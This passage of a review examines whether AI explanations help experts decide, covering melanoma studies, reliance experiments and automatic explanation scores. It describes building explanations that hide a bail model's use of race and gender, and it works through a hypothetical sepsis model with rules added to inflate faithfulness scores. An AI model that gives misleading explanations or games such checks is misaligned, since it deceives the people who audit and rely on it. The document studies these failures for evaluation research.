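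The paper proposes no new measure and reports no experiment. Its main recommendation is to also evaluate whether stated reasons help people make better decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, yet they also suggest that doctors treat a model's reasons as arguments to weigh rather than as an account of how it reached its conclusion. These positions are hard to reconcile. A doctor can check whether a raised lactate supports a diagnosis of sepsis without knowing how the model reached its answer, but someone deciding whether to trust the model with the next patient needs to know how it did so.

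## Do explanations in experts' own terms help them decide?

Doctors can weigh a model's reasons more easily when those reasons use the concepts of their own field. Participants who tested Trepan Reloaded read decision trees better when the trees used general concepts, but they were answering questions about the trees, while a doctor has to answer questions about a patient. Two skin cancer studies tested whether explanations in dermatologists' own vocabulary help them diagnose patients. In both, dermatologists tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from a nevus, an ordinary mole, in magnified photographs, and the researchers checked the answers against biopsies.

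### Explanations made of dermatologists' concepts

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, first compiled an ontology of visual signs from the dermatological literature and from dermatologists' comments. The signs of melanoma include thick branched lines and black dots near the edge of the lesion, and those of a nevus include a single pattern in a single colour. Fourteen board-certified dermatologists, who already knew the diagnoses, then justified them by choosing and outlining the signs that applied to each of 3,611 images.

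The researchers trained a neural network on these annotations to detect the signs. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of melanoma. Training also rewarded the network for relying on the regions the dermatologists had outlined. Its explanations name the signs it found and outline where they are. They faithfully describe how it gets from signs to diagnosis, but not how it recognises a sign in the pixels.

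The study had three phases, at least two weeks apart, and 116 clinicians completed it. All but one were dermatologists or dermatology residents. In the first phase, 109 of them diagnosed 15 images without help and marked the signs behind each diagnosis. In the second phase, the clinicians saw the network's diagnoses, and in the third they saw its explanations as well. The images were the same in every phase, but the clinicians were not told this.

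The network's diagnoses raised the clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of melanomas and nevi identified correctly) from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnoses alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. The network alone scored 81% on these images, so the average clinician would have done better by accepting all its diagnoses.

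The clinicians also rated their confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the network's, both from 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%, both statistically significant. But the published averages imply smaller increases of roughly 3.5% each, with confidence rising from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0. The larger figures appear to be averages of the percentage change for each image, which exaggerate increases. If a clinician's rating rises from 2 to 4 on one image and falls from 4 to 2 on another, the average change is +25%, although the average rating stays at 3.

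Clinicians agreed with the network 79.5% of the time when they saw its explanations, up from 77.1% without them. When the network was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although this increase could be due to chance. Given how often the network was right, these figures imply that agreement with its correct diagnoses rose by only about 2 points. These results don't suggest that the explanations helped clinicians tell the network's correct diagnoses from its wrong ones.

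Chanda and colleagues describe the network's explanations as strongly aligned with those of dermatologists. On a scale from 0 (no signs in common) to 1 (all the same), the overlap between the network's signs and a dermatologist's averaged 0.27, compared with 0.28 between two dermatologists looking at the same image. The network therefore agreed with dermatologists about as well as they agreed with each other, but that isn't very well. Dermatologists give quite different reasons for the same diagnosis even when they share a vocabulary.

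The network's most common explanation for nevi, "melanoma simulator", also explains very little. The term means a harmless lesion that looks like melanoma, and one annotator had chosen it for most of the nevi. Nobody can apply it without first deciding that the lesion is harmless, so it mostly restates the diagnosis.

### A gain of less than half an image

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, ran a similar study with 76 dermatologists and tracked their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, with the AI's diagnosis to help. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images again, this time with an explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists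 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

A gain of 2.8 points on 16 images is about 0.45 of an image per dermatologist. The standardised effect (Cohen's d) was 0.29, which is small by convention. Even a small gain would matter if it held across many patients, since a missed melanoma can be fatal. But both studies used only biopsied lesions, whereas most lesions in a clinic are clearly harmless, and the dermatologists had no patient history to consult.

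A more serious problem is that everyone saw the plain diagnoses first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that radiologists are poor at recognising images they have seen before. That makes memory of particular images a less likely cause, but it does not rule out greater familiarity with the task. A group that saw the plain diagnoses twice would have helped separate the effect of practice from that of the explanations.

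False explanations would be another useful control, to test whether the content of an explanation matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a control for insulin dosing, in which the researchers shuffled the contributions assigned to patients' features without telling the doctors.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several plausible reasons why accuracy improved in 2025 and not in 2024. In the later study, the dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence and trust, and the network was more accurate, scoring 86.5% on its main test set. It also showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the earlier version could list several signs, including doubtful ones. However, the gains were 0.9 points in 2024 and 2.8 points in 2025, and the published p-values imply that chance alone could easily produce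 a gap of that size between two studies.

The new network was also built differently, which weakens the case that its explanations are faithful. It has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs, so the researchers could train it on unannotated images. This separation also means it can diagnose melanoma without relying on the signs it lists. If the explanations did help, it may have been by drawing attention to features of the lesion rather than by describing how the network reached its diagnosis.

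The explanations may also have helped by making dermatologists follow the network more often. In the eye-tracking data, the dermatologists agreed with 644 of the network's 753 diagnoses without explanations and 658 with them. The network was probably more accurate than they were, so deferring to it more would have raised their scores. They looked at more points on the screen when there was an explanation, but there was also more to look at. Where the network was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations.

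Studies of other explanations also find that most of the benefit comes from the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

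Explanations made of concepts may work better under particular conditions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, 2026) reports two studies in which 705 participants used models that first detect concepts and then base their predictions on them, as the 2024 melanoma network does. People could be more accurate than with an unexplained prediction, but only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively interacted with the model, for instance by changing a concept to see how the prediction changed. The melanoma studies met at most the first condition, because the low overlap between clinicians suggests that the signs were hard to identify, and the dermatologists could not change them.

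In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), letting people correct the model's concepts brought their judgments closer to the model's. It did not significantly improve their accuracy, and it could lead them to trust the model too much.

### Familiar reasons for a biased model

Dermatologists' annotations shaped the melanoma network as well as its explanations. A developer can also leave a model unchanged and choose the explanation that experts will like best. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, did this deliberately with a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime.

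Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use and which it should ignore. Most students wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, and produced three explanations of it, each a set of if-then rules that imitates the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

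| What the students saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail and missed court dates | Same answer as the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The most trusted explanation left out the two facts that the model used but the students objected to, and added two that the students wanted but the model didn't use. This explanation was the closest to the experts' idea of a good bail decision. It misdescribed how the model worked, even though it gave the same answer as the model for 98.2% of defendants.

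This is possible because a feature can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. For example, postcode can predict the output of a model that uses income if the two are correlated. If two features were perfectly correlated, an explanation could name the wrong one and still match the model's output every time. Facts about defendants are not perfectly correlated, but a set of permitted facts can together nearly reproduce the effect of race and gender.

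Each group had only about ten students, and the 9.1% is one person out of eleven, but the difference between roughly 10% and 70% or more is still too large to put down to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. Lakkaraju and Bastani measured willingness to deploy the model, so the experiment shows that such explanations can mislead someone approving a system, but not that they lead to worse bail decisions. In a follow-up, six other students could question the model, for example about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

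### When the explanation reveals the bias

Most of the law students who saw race and gender in the rules rejected the model, but clinicians may miss a less obvious warning. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues to test regulators' advice that explanations can limit the harm from a model's errors. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

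Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% higher with an ordinary model's predictions and explanations than without AI. It was 11.3% lower with the predictions of a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The 4.4% gain is weak evidence about explanations because it combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation.

The explanations pointed to a real fault in the model but left clinicians no better protected against it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the state of the bone indicates the patient's age, and conclude that the model was using age in place of signs of disease. A sentence stating that the model relied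 on the patient's age might have been easier to act on, although the experiment did not test one.

### Following the AI more often, right or wrong

Several experiments from 2026 tested explanations on people who were not professionals in the task. These experiments do not concern experts' concepts, but their measurements of accuracy, confidence and reliance help explain the medical results.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 people on visual puzzles in which they had to infer a missing picture from a pattern. They answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing a heatmap or a written explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. After they saw the explanation, their confidence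 rose to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only a language model's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but the increase was smaller with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. A further analysis suggested that much of the added reliance came when the AI was wrong, but this analysis was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

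Explanations did improve decisions in an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. In it, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Mishra and colleagues measured appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept the AI's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. In a task with two possible answers, this is the same as accuracy:

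*accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · r*

Here q is the share of the AI's advice that is right, a is the share of right advice that people accept, and r is the share of wrong advice that they override. Suppose that an explanation makes people accept more advice of every kind, so that a rises by k and r falls by k. Then

*change in accuracy = q · k − (1 − q) · k = (2q − 1) · k*

With q = 0.75 and k = 4 points, accuracy rises by 2 points, even though people are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI were right 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy by 0.8 points.

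The results fit this account fairly well. With explanations, people accepted right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about 3 points. Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. The 2025 melanoma result could have arisen in the same way, and reporting a and r separately would show whether it did. A hospital should want to know, because extra reliance that helps with one model can do harm with a less accurate one.

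### Why a convincing reason may not help

An explanation that agrees with its readers can reassure them even when the agreement is uninformative. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of this by showing some participants what the AI concluded from a car's photographs alone and from its specifications alone. They chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two conclusions agreed. When the conclusions agreed, participants who saw them accepted right advice more often than those who didn't (80.0% versus 70.8%), but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% versus 37.5%).

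Agreement between an AI and its user may have a similar effect. When clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study agreed with the network that a lesion was melanoma, they trusted it somewhat more if it also named the signs they had chosen (a correlation of 0.23). For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because many clinicians rejected the "melanoma simulator" label. Dermatologists might take shared reasons as an independent second opinion, even though the network learned those reasons from dermatologists. If dermatologists tend to misread a certain kind of lesion, the network may have learned to misread it too.

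An explanation may also repeat what an expert already knows. A dermatologist who has spotted the branched lines gains nothing from a caption that names them. If this were the main reason for the small gains, the most experienced dermatologists should have benefited least. The 2024 study found a slight tendency in the other direction. Clinicians who took part in scientific discussions of the technique gained more from explanations, while those who rarely used it got worse. The clinicians who rarely used it had also scored highest with the plain diagnoses, so some of their decline may be a return to their usual level. The 2025 study, which measured experience in years, found no relationship between experience and benefit. Experts' terms may be most useful to people who already know how to apply them, but the evidence is weak.

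The most basic problem is that an explanation can look equally good whether the prediction is right or wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and 90% of its explanations look plausible, for right and wrong predictions alike. A doctor who sees a plausible explanation should still put the chance that the model is right at 80%. If only 45% of the explanations for wrong predictions looked plausible, a plausible explanation would raise that chance to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.09), or 89%, and an implausible one would lower it to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.11), or 42%.

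The first melanoma network could not give that kind of warning just by listing signs. It diagnosed melanoma only when it had detected at least two signs of it, so every false alarm came with at least two reasons a dermatologist would recognise. To catch the error, the dermatologist had to look at the lesion and decide whether the signs were really there, and dermatologists often disagree about that.

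Explanations should help more when readers can check them. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Twenty people saw each kind of support.

| Support | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
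| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI-written explanations improved both acceptance and correction, which greater deference alone could not have done. They were the only form of support with which people beat the AI's score of 60%, and they helped more than explanations written by experts. The groups were small, but the result is a clear exception to the pattern of added confidence without better decisions. This is probably because readers can check each step of a logical argument against the question on the page. In a similar experiment with the visual puzzles, people given written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors.

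People seem to want evidence they can check. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the documents behind each verdict. Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they saw an explanation. Those who had written explanations opened the documents less, but turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate. For a dermatologist, the evidence is the lesion, and an outline showing where a sign is supposed to be may be easier to check than the sign's name. Chanda and colleagues always showed names and outlines together, so we cannot tell from their results which, if either, made a difference.

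## Do automatic scores predict the results of user studies?

Each melanoma study needed dozens of dermatologists and at least two weeks to test one kind of explanation. An automatic score that predicted such results would let developers compare hundreds of designs with almost no time or money. To test whether a score can do this, researchers have to compute it for explanations that people have also judged or used. Few researchers have done so, and most of them asked people to rate the explanations instead of measuring how well people performed a task with them.

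### Seven scores for counterfactual explanations

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested seven common scores for counterfactual explanations. One such explanation is that a model would have classed a mushroom as edible if it had not smelled fishy. The researchers selected 85 counterfactuals, all generated by one method, from datasets on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each was rated by about 24 of the 167 participants on qualities such as whether it was understandable, plausible and satisfying. Participants only rated the explanations and did not have to use them in a task.

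Some of the scores measure how many features change, how large the changes are, or how unrelated the changed features are to each other (diversity). Another, the trust score, compares the altered record with real records:

*trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the class the model now predicts)*

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating (r = 0.31). The other six correlations were smaller than 0.1. Some correlations within single datasets were much larger, but they were inconsistent across datasets. Greater diversity was associated with lower rating numbers for mushrooms and higher ones for obesity, and no score correlated significantly with the ratings for heart disease.

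Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted few, small changes in the mushroom explanations and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. However, their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing it. If they did not reverse it, people's preferences were the opposite, and the trust score's correlation is evidence against using that score. Either way, a developer who chose a score using the mushroom data could choose badly for obesity.

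Researchers often report several scores together, hoping that each covers something the others miss. Liedeker and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven scores. They judged the predictions on explanations left out of the training:

*R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average rating)*

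R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and negative when guessing the average would have worked better. Even the best type of model had an average R² of −0.47. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the case described in detail, the best combination used three scores and reached an R² of 0.33. Adding more scores made the predictions worse.

They conclude that the scores do not complement each other. Another likely reason is that each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations. With so few, each added score gives the model another coincidental pattern to learn, so predictions can get worse even if the score contains some information. The 0.33 was also the best of 127 attempts, so it was probably due in part to luck.

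Noise in the ratings hides part of any link too. Individual participants agreed little with each other, and even the averages were only modestly reliable. For a score that has no random error of its own,

*observed correlation = true correlation · √(reliability of the ratings)*

so with a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35. The study is good evidence that none of these scores can replace people's ratings, but it does not rule out modest links. These can be worth having. If scores and ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that the higher-scoring of two random explanations is also the higher-rated one about 60% of the time.

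### A leaderboard score and its changing link with ratings

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) found a similar mismatch between automatic scores and user-study results for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles. Each system explains its answer by selecting the sentences that support it. The public HotpotQA leaderboard ranks the systems by joint-F1, which measures how closely both the answer and the selected sentences match those that people chose.

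The study compared ten real systems from the leaderboard with five synthetic ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Seventy-five crowdworkers, five per system, each rated 25 answers. They judged whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide this, and whether it helped them understand how the system reached its answer. The researchers also timed them, but most of the human measures were ratings.

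Scores for the answers tracked people's ratings of whether the answers were correct. Scores for the explanations tracked people's ratings less closely, with most correlations below 0.5. Schuff and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together. People's ratings of the explanations fell into a group with three automatic scores: joint precision, joint recall, and a score for how often the answer appears in the selected sentences. Joint-F1, which decides the ranking, fell into a group without any human rating. These groups are tentative because they come from 20 measures of only 15 systems, and joint-F1 did correlate moderately with one of the ratings.

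Schuff and colleagues summarise earlier studies that also found weak correlations between automatic scores and human ratings of written explanations. Kayser and colleagues tested ten scores, and the best had a correlation of 0.29 with human ratings. Clinciu and colleagues tested 11, and the best reached 0.39. In the second study, two different human ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of 0.82, so people's judgments were consistent enough for a better score to predict them.

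Schuff and colleagues also examined systems submitted within 12 months of each other. Joint-F1 had a moderate positive correlation with ratings among early systems, but a low or even negative one among later systems. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. That may be right, but with only ten real systems, each 12-month window contains few. Later systems may also have had more similar scores, which would weaken the correlation even if nobody had designed a system to raise its score.

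### Heatmaps and task performance

Some earlier studies of image classifiers measured how well people performed a task. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 laypeople judged whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. The researchers scored heatmaps from two methods by how well they located the object, using the pointing game and two measures of overlap. For Grad-CAM on photographs of everyday objects, the highest correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was 0.22. For the other method, and for photographs of dog breeds, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

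People often decided correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see the photograph. On the everyday photographs, they were right 72.6% of the time with Grad-CAM, 72.1% with heatmaps from an object detector that did not use the network, and 72.4% with no heatmap. Because the heatmaps barely changed people's accuracy, a score had little to predict. Nguyen and colleagues also computed the correlations only for photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so the correlations do not show whether a better-scoring heatmap helps people catch mistakes.

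Heatmaps from different explanation methods differ in appearance as well as correctness, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of correctness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem with an image study by Colin and colleagues, which found no clear link between correctness scores and people's ability to predict a model's output. Baer and colleagues therefore controlled the correctness of the heatmaps directly. They showed 200 people wavy lines and told them that an AI sorted the lines into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained an added peak or valley, and a heatmap highlighted where to look. Each participant saw heatmaps that overlapped the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice lines with feedback, they predicted the class of 20 more.

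| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More correct heatmaps clearly helped participants, but the benefit was not proportional to the correctness score. Raising correctness from 55% to 70% brought no meaningful improvement, and the difference between 85% and 100% could have been due to chance. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly. The heatmaps marked the relevant locations without identifying which features there mattered.

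This pattern could explain some of the weak correlations in other studies. Researchers who compared methods that were 55% and 70% correct would find no link between correctness and performance, while those who compared 70% with 100% would find a strong one. The experiment used no real model and only one kind of error, a heatmap shifted sideways, so these thresholds may not apply to other explanations.

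### Two scores with better results

Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, proposed a score for explanations of the form "we recommend this film because you watched these three". The software deletes the three films from the user's history, retrains the recommender and checks whether it would still recommend the same film:

*score = (highest predicted score of any other film) − (predicted score of the recommended film)*

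If the recommended film now gets 0.70 and the best alternative gets 0.75, the score is 0.05. A positive score means the recommendation would have changed without the three films. This is a removal test of faithfulness applied to the training data.

To validate the score, Yao and colleagues recruited 400 people and kept the answers of 384. Participants imagined having watched certain films, then read explanations of recommendations and rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on seven questions. The correlations between score and rating ranged from 0.34 to 0.46. On six of the seven questions, they were higher than those of two simpler scores, one based on the recommender's measure of similarity between films and the other on shared genres. Explanations with the highest scores got ratings 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than explanations with the lowest scores did.

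Genre overlap was the better predictor of whether people said the explanation helped them understand how the system worked, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.37. Many participants commented that matching genres made the system easy to understand, yet this recommender learned from viewers' ratings and had no information about genres. People apparently felt they understood the system when its explanation was plausible.

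The survey contained only 12 explanations, so the evidence is weaker than the number of participants makes it look. Even a correlation of 0.44 could be due to chance when it is based on 12 averages. Each explanation also came with a different viewing history, so people may have rated some explanations higher because they liked the recommended film.

*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2023) tests the Degree of Explainability (DoX) against users' performance. DoX is based on the idea that a text explains more if it answers more questions about its subject. The software combines a list of topics with general questions such as "why" and "how", and a language model estimates how well each statement in the text answers each question. The software then discards near-duplicates, adds up the estimates that exceed a threshold, and averages the totals over the questions and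 topics.

Their example is a sentence stating that aspirin treats pain and inflammation because it inhibits the production of prostaglandins. For the topic "aspirin", the statement about its use gets 0.8 for "why" and 0.6 for "how", and the statement about prostaglandins gets 0.6 and 0.8. Each question therefore totals 1.4, and so does their average. "Prostaglandins" averages 0.7. Every estimate for "pain" and "inflammation" is below the threshold, so they get 0:

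*DoX = (1.4 + 0.7 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.525*

Sovrano and Vitali compared DoX with quiz results from two earlier user studies, one with 103 people and a credit approval system, the other with 89 people and a heart disease predictor. Some participants saw only the system's output and a standard explanation. Others could also consult at least 50 web pages of background. The extra pages raised DoX from 0.5 to 7.45 for credit and from 0.17 to 8.65 for heart disease. Participants who had the extra pages did significantly better on the questions that the standard explanation could not answer.

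A quiz is a better test than a rating, but this one was an easy test of DoX. Fifteen of the 18 heart disease questions, such as what LDL is, had answers only in the extra pages. Sovrano and Vitali also took the topics for DoX from the quizzes. The result shows only that people can answer more questions when the text contains the answers, not that DoX can identify the better of two explanations of similar length.

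The correlation between DoX and quiz results was 0.62 but not significant (p = 0.38), which implies only four data points. DoX also does not check whether statements are true, and it generally rises as a text gets longer. Sovrano and Vitali recommend it as an inexpensive check during development, not as a complete substitute for user studies. That is reasonable for documentation, since a text that doesn't address users' questions won't help them. But a longer explanation might score higher and still be less useful to a nurse responding to a sepsis alert.

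### When the human measure is also a proxy

A score can predict people's ratings and still fail to predict whether explanations help them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, used photographs of meals to demonstrate this problem. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgments either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

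In one experiment, 183 people did a simplified task, predicting what the AI would decide. In a second, 65 people saw the AI's advice with explanations and made their own decisions about the fat content.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
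| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The most important difference was that people caught far more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals, but the simplified task did not reveal this. Asking the decision-makers which explanation they preferred would have been even more misleading, because most chose the ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

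They attribute the reversal to mental effort. People who had to predict the AI's answer had to study its explanation, and they found the lists of ingredients more demanding. People making their own decisions could skip the explanation and accept the advice, which they may have done more often when it came with a list. Baer and colleagues also found that people's impressions of how well they understood the AI were unreliable. With heatmaps that were 55% correct, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they predicted its answers hardly better than chance.

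Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue more generally that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality. If so, a score validated against satisfaction has been validated against another proxy. Two strong links do not guarantee a third, either. If a score has a correlation of *a* with ratings, and ratings have a correlation of *b* with performance, then the correlation between score and performance can lie anywhere in the range

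*a·b ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))*

If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, far higher than most of the correlations in these studies, the correlation between the score and performance could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, so the score might predict performance perfectly or not at all.

### What validating a score requires

Validating a score has to start with a particular user and task. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) gives the example of an explanation of why a social media post is misleading. Readers may find the explanation plausible and still share the post, so a developer who wants to limit misinformation should measure sharing. For a sepsis alert, the user might be an emergency nurse deciding whom to treat first. A score validated for that nurse would still be untested for someone auditing the model.

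The user study has to measure how well people do the task, including how often they reject wrong advice. It also needs a condition with no explanation and preferably one with a meaningless explanation. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) included a meaningless explanation and found that real feature attributions helped people only marginally. If no explanation in a study improves performance, the study cannot show that a score identifies helpful explanations.

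Developers mostly use scores to choose between explanation methods, so a validation study has to compare many methods. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* between score and performance, the number needed is roughly

*n = 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²*

This comes to about 20 methods for a correlation of 0.6 and 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Baer and colleagues used about 50 people for each level of correctness. At that rate, 20 methods would take 1,000 participants, which is feasible online but not with intensive care doctors. A study this large makes most sense for a score that many developers will use afterwards.

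A link between a score and user results in one study may not hold in another, as the conflicting results for mushrooms and obesity show. Researchers should therefore fix the score and its settings, then test its predictions on new data and new users. Such testing matters even more when a model has learned the score from human judgments. Schlegel and colleagues suggest developing scores of this kind but warn that the scoring model may learn misleading shortcuts from its training data.

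An automatic score must also keep predicting user-study results after developers start tuning their methods to raise it. To check this, researchers can tune a method, then repeat the user study with the original and tuned versions. If the score has risen but users do no better, the score is no longer a reliable predictor.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, dramatically raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. They did this by exploiting the unnatural inputs that these tests create, on which a model can behave differently.

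A sepsis model could do the same. Suppose it reads 20 measurements and its alert page stars four. A developer adds two rules: the risk is 0 if exactly four measurements are missing, and 1 if only four are present. For a patient with a risk of 0.9, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, the highest possible value for that patient. Sufficiency is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is better than a perfect 0. The scores would be the same whichever four measurements the page starred, and with a complete record the nurse would see the same alert and stars as before the rules were added.

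## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

Removal scores don't involve a user, such as a nurse, making a decision. Tests with simulated users include the decision task but have a model do it instead of a person. Some researchers train a small model to do the task from the explanation. Others ask a language model to answer as a participant would, or to rate the explanation.

### Training a model to do the user's task

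*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called SimEvals. The researcher first turns the questions of a planned user study into a dataset. Each example contains what a participant would see, such as a record with its SHAP values, and is labelled with the right answer to the question. The researcher then trains a model, called the agent, on these examples, much as participants practise with feedback, and measures its accuracy on new ones. She does this once for each explanation method and once without an explanation, and compares the accuracies.

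Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In forward simulation, the agent predicts the model's output. In counterfactual reasoning, it judges whether a piece of furniture would cost more if it were longer. In the data error task, it judges whether a model's training data contain a particular fault, in which the average age of 38 has replaced the real age of 10% of high-income people. The human results for forward simulation come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two tasks, the researchers recruited 20 crowdworkers for each type of support.

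| Task | Support | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
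| | No explanation | 67.3% | 40.7% |

A generalised additive model (GAM), such as the sum of curves that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records, is its own explanation. Wherever the agent did much better with one explanation than with another, people did too. The best explanation also depended on the task. LIME was the most helpful for furniture prices but much less helpful than SHAP for finding the data error.

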